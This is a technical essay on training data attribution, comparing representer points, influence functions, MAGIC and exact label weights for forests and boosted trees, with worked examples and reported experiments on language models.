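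The best-known division of this kind comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that a network's score for a class, before the softmax, equals

sum over training cases of αᵢ × (features of case i · features of the query)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of features together and adding up. The coefficient αᵢ is −1/(2λn) times the derivative of case i's loss with respect to its score, where n is the number of training cases and λ is the strength of the penalty. Yeh and colleagues call each term of the sum a representer value.

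When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss with respect to the last layer is zero, so the penalty's gradient exactly cancels the gradient from the training cases. The last layer must then be a sum of the training cases' features, each multiplied by that case's αᵢ. Multiplying that sum by the query's features gives the formula.

The theorem requires that the training loss include a squared penalty on the last layer and that training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The formula covers only the scores before the softmax, not the probabilities. Yeh and colleagues warn that training must reach the stationary point precisely, and they use a more careful optimiser at the end of training to do this.

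Representer values add up exactly, but they are not labels times weights. For a softmax classifier, the coefficient αᵢ of a training case is proportional to the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus the probability that the network gives to that class. If the network gives 99% probability to "deer" for a training photograph of a deer, that photograph therefore has a very small coefficient. The network's probabilities depend on all the training labels, so the coefficients do too.

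Ridge regression allows both divisions and shows how much they can differ. Its coefficient for each training case is that case's residual divided by the penalty.

| | Case 1 (label 2) | Case 2 (label 5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × label | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Representer value | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The fitted line passes exactly through case 1, so case 1's residual and representer value are both zero, and the method attributes the whole prediction to case 2. But a label can affect a prediction even when its case has a representer value of zero. Here, raising case 1's label by 1 would raise the prediction by 0.5.

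Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, generalize this form of explanation. They list properties that an explanation by training cases should have, and prove that the only scores with these properties are products of a training case's importance and its similarity to the query. One of the properties is that a case with no score for its own prediction must have no score for any other. Case 1's representer values satisfy this property, although raising its label would also change its own fitted value by 1/6. Tsai and colleagues leave the choice of similarity measure to the user. Different measures give different scores, and the scores add up exactly to the prediction only if the chosen measure can reproduce the model.

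Representer values can still be useful. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals, and their labels named the other animal. In another test, they flipped 40% of the labels on photographs of cars and horses, then checked the images in order of coefficient size, starting with the largest. This uncovered as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and correcting them produced a more accurate model than the other methods they tested did.

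### Why pretrained language models do not qualify

A language model is also a softmax classifier, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. But pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text, does not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Developers generally end pretraining when they have used up a budget of computing time or data, not when the gradient reaches zero. Many shrink the parameters slightly at every step, but with the usual optimisers this is not equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. Some models also use the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which adds a term to the last layer's gradient that is missing from the proof. Even if all the conditions held, the sum would explain the scores, not the probabilities from which a program picks the next token.

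Yeh and colleagues adapt already trained networks by freezing the hidden layers and refitting the last layer with a penalty, so that its outputs approximate the original network's. On an image classifier, this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the new outputs and the original ones was almost 1.

For a language model, the same procedure would need far more storage. Storing 4,096 features for each of a trillion token positions, at two bytes per number, takes about 8 petabytes. The refit also uses the original network's outputs as targets instead of the true labels, so each coefficient reflects the gap between the imitation and the original on that case. The actual next token in the training text no longer appears in the formula. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues avoid this problem by refitting to the true labels, which is easy for them because their labels are quantities and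 their datasets are small.

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes a more general limitation of representer points, that they depend only on the final layer's features, while influence functions use the whole model. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for language. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that last-layer scores are poor because different texts share so many features there, and recommends the first layer. However, its evidence about the last layer comes from models that output a single classification score. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, corrupted part of the training data for four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of cases with the worst scores, and retrained. They found that scores from the middle attention layers, which combine information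 from different tokens, worked best. An exact account of the last layer can therefore miss much of a training text's effect on earlier layers.

Some methods use the final layer's features only to measure similarity. One such method in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) represents a whole document by the features at its last token. These scores take little compute, but without coefficients they do not add up to the model's output.

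### Accounts of the whole training run

Another approach tracks all the parameters through training instead of relying on a fixed last layer. Each step of gradient descent slightly changes the prediction for a query, and that change is the sum of contributions from the training cases in the step. A case contributes more if the model's error on it is large and if its gradient points in a similar direction to the query's, because the same parameter changes then move both predictions. Adding the changes from all the steps to the initial prediction gives the final prediction.

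Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a version of this for infinitely small steps:

prediction = initial prediction + sum over training cases of aᵢ × K(query, case i)

The path kernel, K, sums the similarity between the two gradients over all of training. The coefficient aᵢ is an average of the negative loss derivative during training. Domingos concludes that a trained network in effect stores its training examples and compares each query with them.

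That makes networks look a lot like forests, but the coefficients depend on the labels. With squared error, the negative loss derivative is the label minus the model's current prediction, which depends on what the model has learned from every other label so far. Domingos also notes that the coefficients depend on the query, unlike those of an ordinary kernel method.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for infinitely small steps. For each step, the method holds the training cases' gradients fixed and averages the query's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. On a small network, the result matched the predictions to machine precision. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, a close match needed about 200 points along each step, and the single point used in earlier work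 gave visibly wrong results. The method requires a saved copy of the model from every training step.

If a classifier outputs the logarithm of each class's probability, the loss derivative depends only on the label and stays constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues can then combine all the training steps into one kernel with constant coefficients. The labels still influence the kernel, however, because it consists of gradients at the parameter values the model passed through, and the labels determined that path. Bell and colleagues observe that most contributions to a prediction measure an overall change in the network's internal representation, not how close a training case is to the query.

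Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, come closest to weights of the forest kind. They treat each training step as linear and assume squared error. The first step then adds a weighted sum of the labels to the initial prediction. The second adds another weighted sum, minus terms for what the model already predicts, and these are weighted sums of the labels too. Substituting one into the next all the way through training gives

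prediction = sum of (weight × label) + a constant that depends on the initial network

The straight-line example shows how this differs from the accounts of Domingos and of Bell and colleagues. After two steps of gradient descent, the prediction for the query is 5.4.

| | Case 1 (label 2) | Case 2 (label 5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at each step × gradient similarity | 0.84 | 4.56 | 5.4 |
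| Weight × label | 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 5.4 |

In the upper row, case 2's contribution at the second step depends on the model's remaining error on that case, and therefore on case 1's label. The lower row separates the labels completely. For a straight line, the weights are valid whatever the labels are, because the gradients never change. In a real network the gradients change during training, so Jeffares and colleagues' weights are label sensitivities only if the gradients at every step are held at their original values.

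The approximation is accurate when steps are small. For a three-layer network trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s, the error was negligible at low learning rates, and orders of magnitude smaller than with a single linear approximation around the starting point. But the method needs a gradient for every training case and every query at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues say is probably too much computation for very large networks and datasets.

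They also found that gradient-boosted trees have the same formula, with a different kernel. A tree's kernel is the training case's weight in that tree, so its values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over the training cases for any query. A network's kernel has no such limits. On standard tabular datasets, the networks' kernels took more extreme values as the queries became more unusual, and their accuracy fell faster than that of the boosted trees. This gives trees an advantage in the size and stability of the weights, but the weights exist for both models.

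### A forest's cuts are its learned features

The parallel is even closer for a single regression tree. We can give each training case one feature per leaf, equal to 1 if the case falls into that leaf and 0 otherwise. An ordinary least-squares regression on these features, without a penalty, predicts the average label in each leaf, exactly as the tree does, because the average minimizes the total squared error. In the earlier six-case data, tree A has two such features, and the formula for regression weights gives cases 3 to 6 a weight of 1/4 each and the other two cases 0, the same weights we get by counting the members of the leaf.

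A regression tree is thus a linear last layer on top of learned features, and its cuts define those features as a network's hidden layers do. A forest averages many such models, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues average networks trained from different starting points. On this view, the comparison in favour of forests is unfair because it holds a forest's cuts fixed but lets a network's features change. Geertsema and Lu's proof that a broad class of networks has no exact weights concerns networks trained end to end. A forest's weights can also change with the labels if its cuts aren't held fixed.

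Forests keep some practical advantages over networks. Tree software already computes the least-squares answer in every leaf, so the weights describe the original model without a refit or a choice of penalty. A forest that averages class proportions also has exact weights for its probabilities, whereas a softmax network's weights divide only its scores among the training cases. The case for parity is therefore strongest for networks that predict quantities and have training sets small enough to allow a refit, and weakest for pretrained language models.

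## The case for retraining effects: influence estimates and their accuracy for language models

A company finds that its language model repeats a false claim about a medicine. It could delete the web pages that make the claim and retrain the model, but first it wants to know whether that would help. It cannot learn this from weights that describe the finished model. On the view that only retraining effects count, the purpose of attribution is to answer such questions, and an approximate answer to them is more useful than an exact answer to a different question.

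The example of the four flats supports this view. The answer was exactly 350 with the cut held fixed, but about 783 after retraining. For someone who plans to correct the rent and retrain, an estimate of the retrained figure would be far more useful than the exact 350, even if the estimate were off by 20%.

But the estimate does have to be close to the true effect of retraining. If a company deletes a million pages based on scores unrelated to the true effects, it gains nothing from having chosen the right quantity to estimate. For language models, the argument therefore depends on how accurate the available estimates are.

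### From deleting a case to a formula

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics to neural networks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation. Deleting a case is the same as reducing its weight in the training loss to zero, and a weight can change gradually, so the derivation can use calculus.

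The first step is to give one case a small extra weight, ε, so that training minimises

average loss over all n cases + ε × loss on the case

With ε = 0, this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/n, the case drops out.

The second step is to follow the optimum as ε changes. At the best parameters, the gradient of this total is zero. A slight change in ε upsets that balance, and the parameters have to move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian, H, records as a table of second derivatives. In a strongly curved direction a small movement is enough, while a flat direction needs a large one:

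change in parameters per unit of ε = −H⁻¹ × gradient of the case's loss

The third step projects this movement onto the query. Multiplying it by the gradient of the query's loss, and setting ε to −1/n, gives

change in the query's loss after removal ≈ (1/n) × query's gradient · H⁻¹ × case's gradient

As before, a positive value means that the case helped.

The hospital average from earlier has a single parameter, the predicted stay of 6 days. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for the fifteen-day patient is 6 − 15 = −9. The prediction rises by 9 days per unit of ε, so setting ε to −1/4 to remove the patient gives an estimated fall of 2.25 days, compared with a true fall of 3 days. The estimate is too small because it equals leverage times residual, 0.25 × 9, which the exact formula for regression also divides by 1 − h. With a million patients, each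 patient's leverage would be one millionth, and omitting this division would hardly change the result.

The formula also works well for larger models if their loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes its predictions in such settings as near-perfect for many changes to the data, but language models do not have a convex loss.

### Where the derivation fails for language models

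The second step, like the representer formula, requires parameters at which the gradient is zero. Pretraining usually ends before the gradient reaches zero, so there is no optimum for this step to follow.

The loss surface also has zero curvature in some directions, which leaves H without an inverse, and negative curvature in others, where the formula moves the parameters the wrong way. Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that has no negative curvature for the usual losses, and add a small constant, called the damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping prevents flat directions from dominating. In a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, for example, the inverse would multiply the gradient by 10,000, and a damping of 0.01 reduces that factor to 99.

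Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that these repairs change what the formula estimates. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the repaired formula as the exact influence for a different object, the proximal Bregman response function. This is the model that minimises

average change in outputs on the training cases + ε × loss on the case + (damping / 2) × squared distance from the trained parameters

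The first term compares the new outputs with those of the trained model, not with the true labels. For a negative ε, the minimum is therefore an edited version of the trained model that does worse on one case and otherwise stays close to the original. This edited model can be very different from one trained without the case. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests estimates for groups of cases against the edited model instead of a retrained one.

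This considerably weakens the argument for influence functions. The standard estimate for a language model keeps the model near the point where training left it, so advocates of influence functions can't fault forest weights alone for holding the cuts fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the original form without these repairs performs poorly in practice, so going back to it would not solve the problem.

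The remaining approximations save computation. A model with 125 million parameters has a Hessian with about 16 quadrillion entries. K-FAC, a widely used approximation, ignores curvature that links different layers. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the layer's input multiplied by an error signal at its output. K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, so it needs only one table for each. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the two tables have 10 million entries in total, compared with 5.6 trillion for the layer's full block of the Hessian.

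*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a refinement called EK-FAC. TrackStar (Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates curvature from how the gradients of training cases and queries vary, and gives less weight to the directions that dominate the queries. GradSim, the simplest method, measures how similar two gradients are without correcting for curvature.

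Even with an easier-to-compute substitute for the Hessian, storing a full gradient for every training case takes too much space. Sindlinger and colleagues use random projection to compress the gradient of each layer's weight table to 4,096 numbers, which preserves the similarity between two gradients on average but not for every pair. They also scale all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones do not dominate. The resulting score, which lies between −1 and 1, can rank training cases but no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change.

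They also score only a sample of the corpus, 5 million of 146 million sentences for the largest model, and leave out the layer that turns features into token scores. The exact accounts of pretrained networks described earlier cover only that layer.

### Do the top-ranked sentences contain the right evidence?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores still identify relevant training text after all these approximations. They chose a property that a model might learn and removed the sentences with that property from the corpus as thoroughly as they could. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. If only the first model got a test sentence right, they attributed its success to the removed sentences. Finally, they counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

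The models resembled GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, and the tests were pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", where the model should prefer the first. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the largest model.

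| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after filtering | GradSim hits | TrackStar hits | K-FAC hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
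| "himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four. For comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 found the right sentences for "himself" every time, roughly matched K-FAC on the word order of questions, and did worse on the other two. Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because they had built that set by searching for the pronouns.

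For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the best method's top ten results mentioned both entities with one corpus, and at most 26% with Wikipedia. Random selection would almost never find such sentences. Keyword search (BM25) did worse than the influence methods, but contrasting pairs put it at a disadvantage. When the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in "France" and "Germany", subtracting the incorrect sentence's score leaves a search for "France". BM25 improved substantially when it used the correct sentence alone. That test is also more realistic, since a user tracing an output rarely has a matching wrong answer to subtract.

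Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model choose "himself". Of the top ten sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked high because scaling the gradients gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

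Some of these may not be errors if the goal is to estimate retraining effects. A model may learn that Paris is a likely answer to questions about France from sentences that never say it is the capital, and removing those sentences would then have an effect. A hit doesn't prove a removal effect either, because Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences with a property at once and never retrained with only the ten top-ranked ones removed. They therefore measured relevance more than removal effects.

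The percentages also depend on details of the test. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the models' scores for sentence length, a different set of test sentences qualified. K-FAC's result for "himself" rose from 30.3% to 46.2%. Its result for words like "anymore" fell from 50.9% to 27.5%, based on eight test sentences instead of 33. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same.

### Different methods produce different rankings

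Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues got a much worse result for TrackStar in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). They had a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts write 25 texts, took the ten top-ranked training passages for each, and trained the model on those passages for one more step. If the passages matter to a text, this step should change the text's probability a lot. The average change was 8.9% with TrackStar's passages, 8.8% with random ones and 57% with BM25's.

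Berdoz and colleagues' own method trains the model briefly towards the text and briefly away from it, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two versions. With these passages, the probability changed by 77.7%. They also retrained a model of literary texts without the top-ranked passages for four generated sentences, and the loss on those sentences rose more when their method had chosen the passages than when the other methods had.

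Four sentences is a small sample. The one-step test also favours passages that closely resemble the text, because extra training on a near-copy of a sentence makes that sentence more probable whether or not the model relied on the copy in its original training. Berdoz and colleagues also left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to the queries. Still, it is hard to have much confidence in a method that performs best for facts in one test and no better than chance in another.

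*Under the Influence* and this work each compare a few methods on one kind of model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* covers twelve methods, five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods rely on gradients, the model's internal features, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that use the same kind of information and little between methods that use different kinds. The pattern was similar across models but varied with the task.

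Rankings that differ this much cannot all be close to the removal effects, but comparing the methods only with one another does not show which is right. The choice of method could determine which authors receive money or which documents a company deletes.

### Deleting influential cases and rewriting them

The most direct test is to act on the scores and retrain. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) did this with four open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied supervised fine-tuning, a shorter phase after pretraining in which a model learns from instructions paired with good responses. The behaviour they examined was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer.

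Using EK-FAC, they ranked the fine-tuning cases by their estimated effect on this behaviour. One high-scoring case paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking, deleted those cases or doubled their weight, and retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order. If the scores were right, deleting the supposedly helpful cases should have made the model decline less often, and doubling their weight should have made it decline more often. Neither happened reliably, and some changes went in the opposite direction. The selected cases did not consistently do better than random ones.

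Luo and colleagues then kept the same instructions and replaced the responses. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses answered. Both effects were much larger than when they used randomly chosen cases. They repeated the experiment on the largest model, this time with refusals of harmful requests. With the unchanged training data, the model had a safety score of 0.841 on one standard benchmark.

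| Change to the selected cases | "Helpful" cases | "Harmful" cases | Random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful cases lowered the score and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it, the reverse of what the estimates predicted. Deleting random cases had a larger effect than deleting either selected group, so the differences in the first two rows are probably mostly noise. Rewriting cases as compliance lowered the score far more, especially for the helpful ones. On another benchmark, however, rewriting the helpful cases lowered the score only slightly more than rewriting random ones did (from 0.792 to 0.334, compared with 0.346).

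Redundancy may explain why deletion has so little effect. If a model can also learn when to decline from the remaining 97.5% of the data, no small group of cases is indispensable, and even a perfect estimate of removal effects would be small. Replacing a response changes the label and leaves the inputs alone. As with the wooden beams, changing a case's label can therefore matter a great deal even when deleting the case matters very little. Influence functions estimate the effect of reweighting, but in these experiments they were more useful for choosing which labels to change.

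### Differentiating through one training run

Despite the poor results so far, Ilyas and Engstrom showed that removal effects in the neural networks they tested are regular enough for a first-order estimate. Their method, MAGIC, treats the whole training run as one calculation that starts with a weight for each training case and ends with the loss on a query. With the initial parameters and the order of the data held fixed, the same weights always give the same loss, and the chain rule gives its derivative with respect to each weight. The method needs neither an optimum nor a Hessian at the end of training.

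The straight-line example from the previous section shows what this involves. Its two training cases have features 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 5. After two steps of gradient descent, the slope is 1.8 and the prediction for the query is 5.4. A small increase in the weight of case 2 raises the slope after the first step by 1.0 times that increase. The second step halves this effect to 0.5, because a steeper line leaves smaller errors to correct, but the extra weight in that step adds 0.52. The total effect on the slope is 1.02 times the increase. The query's feature is 3, so the prediction rises by 3.06 times the increase.

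| | Estimated fall after removal | Actual fall after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Case 2 | 3.06 | 4.26 |

The derivatives are exact, but they describe small changes, and deleting one of two cases is a large change. In realistic datasets, deleting one case removes a much smaller share of the data.

MAGIC starts from the query's loss and works backwards through the training steps, which yields the derivatives for all training cases at once. To test the results, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly dropped a random part of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual loss with the predicted one. They measured the agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to that order. When they dropped 1% of the data, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier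 methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Unlike the earlier methods, MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly. Its accuracy fell as they dropped more data, up to a maximum of 20%.

These are by far the best results for removal effects in neural networks, and they support the view that retraining effects can be the target of attribution. But each query requires its own pass through the training run, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on the small image classifier took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, much less than the earlier methods needed. Those methods do most of their computation once and can then handle many queries with little more, whereas a thousand queries with MAGIC take as much compute as several thousand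 training runs. If pretraining a language model takes three months, a single query would take at least nine months on the same hardware.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the case weights change the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned an existing model in both of their language-model experiments, so the agreement with retraining does not cover what the models learned in pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it does not scale well to many queries.

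### The same data can produce different models

MAGIC holds the initial parameters and the order of the data fixed. In ordinary retraining, both change with the random seed, the number that sets these random choices, so repeated runs differ. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that a dataset determines a distribution of models, from which each training run draws one. The effect of removing training cases is then the difference between the distributions with and without them.

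Measuring even the true effect of deleting a document therefore takes many training runs. If the deletion raises the average loss on a query by 0.01, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single pair of runs is almost useless for measuring the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 800 runs with the document and 800 without it.

The fact experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, who trained with one seed and shuffled the data separately for each model, may show some of this noise. The model trained without the supporting Wikipedia sentences got 261 facts wrong that the full model had got right, and 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. They attribute such gains to changes in the competing answers. But if some of the changes in both directions were random, some of the 261 facts did not depend on the removed sentences, and no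 attribution method could have traced them to those sentences.

Noise also limits how well any estimate can score. *Traceprop* reports correlations with retraining of about 0.64 for the best methods on a very small transformer, the type of network used for language models. On a model with 160 million parameters, the results of retraining varied so much that no method stood out from the rest. Ilyas and Engstrom express the limit as a formula:

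expected squared error = (estimate − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

A better method can reduce only the first term.

Comparing averages can also miss part of a training case's effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one case shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring case shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. They therefore propose measuring changes in the variance or the whole distribution as well as in the mean. A developer who wants retraining to give consistent results might care more about the second case.

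In the same work, Mlodozeniec and colleagues give influence functions a better foundation than the original derivation does. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the classical formula approximates the result of differentiating through training if training goes on long enough. The proof doesn't require a convex loss or a single optimum, so it may explain why the formula often finds relevant cases even though its original assumptions are false. However, pretraining often goes through the data only once, which may be too short for the result to apply.

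Whether the seed should stay fixed depends on the question. An author who wants to know whether a book affected a particular model is asking about one training run, which is the case MAGIC handles. A company choosing data for its next model cannot know how the random choices will turn out, so it needs the average effect over many seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's estimates over several seeds would provide this, but each added seed increases the compute needed per query.

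## Where predictions stop being linear in the training labels

Once a forest's cuts are fixed, its weights for a given query don't depend on the training labels. The three views first differ on which other models have such weights. Gradient boosting is the obvious model to check, since it also uses trees but adds their outputs instead of averaging them.

### Boosted trees

Boosting with squared error starts by predicting the average training label for every case. The first tree fits the residuals from that average. The algorithm multiplies the tree's output by a learning rate, such as 0.1, adds the result to the prediction, and computes new residuals for the next tree.

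A label therefore affects a prediction through a long chain of corrections. In the 2026 version of *AXIL*, Geertsema and Lu prove that the prediction is still linear in the labels as long as the leaves stay fixed. They keep the weights in a table, K, with one row per prediction and one column per training case, and update it after each tree:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + rate × Wₜ (I − Kₜ₋₁)

Kₜ₋₁ holds the weights before tree t. I is the identity matrix, so I − Kₜ₋₁ turns labels into residuals. Wₜ replaces each residual with the average residual in its leaf. Every entry of K₀ is 1/n, because the first prediction is the average of the n training labels.

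Their smallest example has four cases, two trees and a learning rate of 1/2. We can treat the cases as flats, where the first tree separates small from large and the second separates suburban from central. The table shows the weights in the prediction for a small suburban flat.

| Flat | Rent | Weight at the start | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, suburban | 500 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
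| Small, central | 700 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Large, suburban | 900 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Large, central | 1,500 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| **Prediction** | | 900 | 750 | 650 |

The average rent is 900, so the two small flats have residuals of −400 and −200. Tree 1 outputs their average, −300, and adding half of that lowers the prediction to 750. The two suburban flats now have residuals of −250 and −150. Tree 2 outputs −200, and adding half of that lowers the prediction to 650.

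The recursion applies the same arithmetic to the weights. After tree 1, the small suburban flat's residual is its label minus its prediction, which gives the four labels weights of 5/8, −3/8, −1/8 and −1/8. For the large suburban flat, the weights are −1/8, −1/8, 5/8 and −3/8. The two rows average to 1/4, −1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. Adding half of this average to the weights after tree 1 gives the last column.

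These happen to be the weights that a forest of the same two trees would have. But with a learning rate of 1, the final weights would be 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4, and the prediction would be 400. The negative weight belongs to the large central flat. If its rent were 100 higher, tree 1 would predict 50 more for large flats. The large suburban flat's own rent would not change, so its residual would fall by 50. Tree 2 averages that residual with the small suburban flat's, so its output for suburban flats would fall by 25.

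This response is reasonable because the model treats size and location as separate effects. A higher rent for a large central flat makes both size and a central location look more valuable, and the small suburban flat has neither. A lower learning rate only delays the negative weight. At a rate of 0.1, the large central flat has a weight of 0.2 after the first two trees, but if boosting keeps alternating between the same two trees, that weight turns negative at the fourteenth.

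The weights in a prediction always sum to 1. A residual is a label minus a prediction, so its weights sum to 0, as do those in any average of residuals. Each tree therefore moves weight between cases without changing the total, and adding 100 to every rent adds 100 to every prediction. If every tree learns from all the cases, each case's weights also sum to 1 across the predictions for the whole training set, so this total can't show which cases matter most to the model overall.

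For a million training cases, the full table K would need 8 terabytes. Geertsema and Lu avoid building it by working backwards from a single prediction. For the small suburban flat, again at a rate of 1/2, the procedure starts with a 1 for that flat and 0 for the others. It averages these numbers within the leaves of tree 2 and halves the result, which gives (1/4, 0, 1/4, 0). This is the first contribution to the weights. Subtracting it from the starting numbers leaves (3/4, 0, −1/4, 0). The same step with tree 1 contributes (3/16, 3/16, −1/16, −1/16). After this is subtracted too, the remaining numbers sum to 1/4, which the procedure divides equally among the four flats, giving 1/16 each. The three contributions add up to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), as before.

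The time per explanation is proportional to the number of trees times the number of training cases. With 100 trees on a desktop computer, ten explanations took 12 seconds for a million cases and two minutes for ten million. The procedure needs only the learning rate and a record of which leaf each case falls into. If each tree learned from a random subset of the cases, it also needs a record of which cases each tree used, which the popular package LightGBM does not provide.

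### Comparing the weights with other scores

In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) adapted several attribution methods for neural networks to boosted trees, including BoostIn and TREX. BoostIn goes through the trees in order. With squared error, it essentially multiplies a training case's residual by the query's residual in each tree where the two cases share a leaf, and adds up the products. TREX fits a second model to imitate the boosted trees, then uses the representer formula to split that model's prediction among the training cases.

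Geertsema and Lu tested whether such scores can stand in for label sensitivities. They used 20 datasets with 252 to 10,000 cases. In each, they picked 30 training cases, raised each label by one standard deviation, and computed the resulting changes in up to 50 test predictions with the leaves fixed. They then correlated these changes with those implied by each method's scores.

| Method | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
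|---|---|---|---|
| AXIL | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TREX | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| BoostIn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

AXIL scores perfectly by construction, because its weights define the correct answer in this test. The useful finding is that the other methods' scores are far from AXIL's, by amounts that are hard to predict. For example, TREX's highest correlation and BoostIn's lowest come from the same dataset.

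BoostIn may still be good at its own task, estimating effects on the query's loss. Its scores include the training case's residual, so a case that the model fits well gets a score near zero even if its label has a large weight. BoostIn is unsuitable for working out what would happen if a label were different, but the test does not show which method is best at finding cases to delete.

### Tree models without fixed weights

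A prediction is linear in the labels if every step between the labels and the output is linear. Regression forests qualify because they only take averages, and so do classification forests that average class proportions, such as Boström's.

When a forest takes a majority vote, its predictions are not linear in the training labels. In a leaf with five cases of the same class, changing one label doesn't change the vote, even though a weight of 1/5 implies a change of 0.2. Changing three labels reverses the vote. Rhodes and colleagues proved that the weighted sum of the actual labels equals the prediction for voting forests with single-class leaves, but these weights can't be used to calculate how the prediction would change if the labels changed.

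In boosted classifiers that use the log loss, the score is nonlinear in the training labels even before the first tree. This starting score is the log-odds of the positive class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of positive labels. With ten training cases, going from one positive label to two raises the score by 0.81, from −2.20 to −1.39, but going from five to six raises it by only 0.41, so the effect of one label depends on the others. Each tree then learns from the labels minus the predicted probabilities, and converting scores to probabilities adds more nonlinearity. Geertsema and Lu prove that with one tree, such a classifier has no fixed weights if it has at least three training cases and both classes are present. With more trees, the predictions could become linear only if the later trees exactly cancelled the nonlinearity of the starting score.

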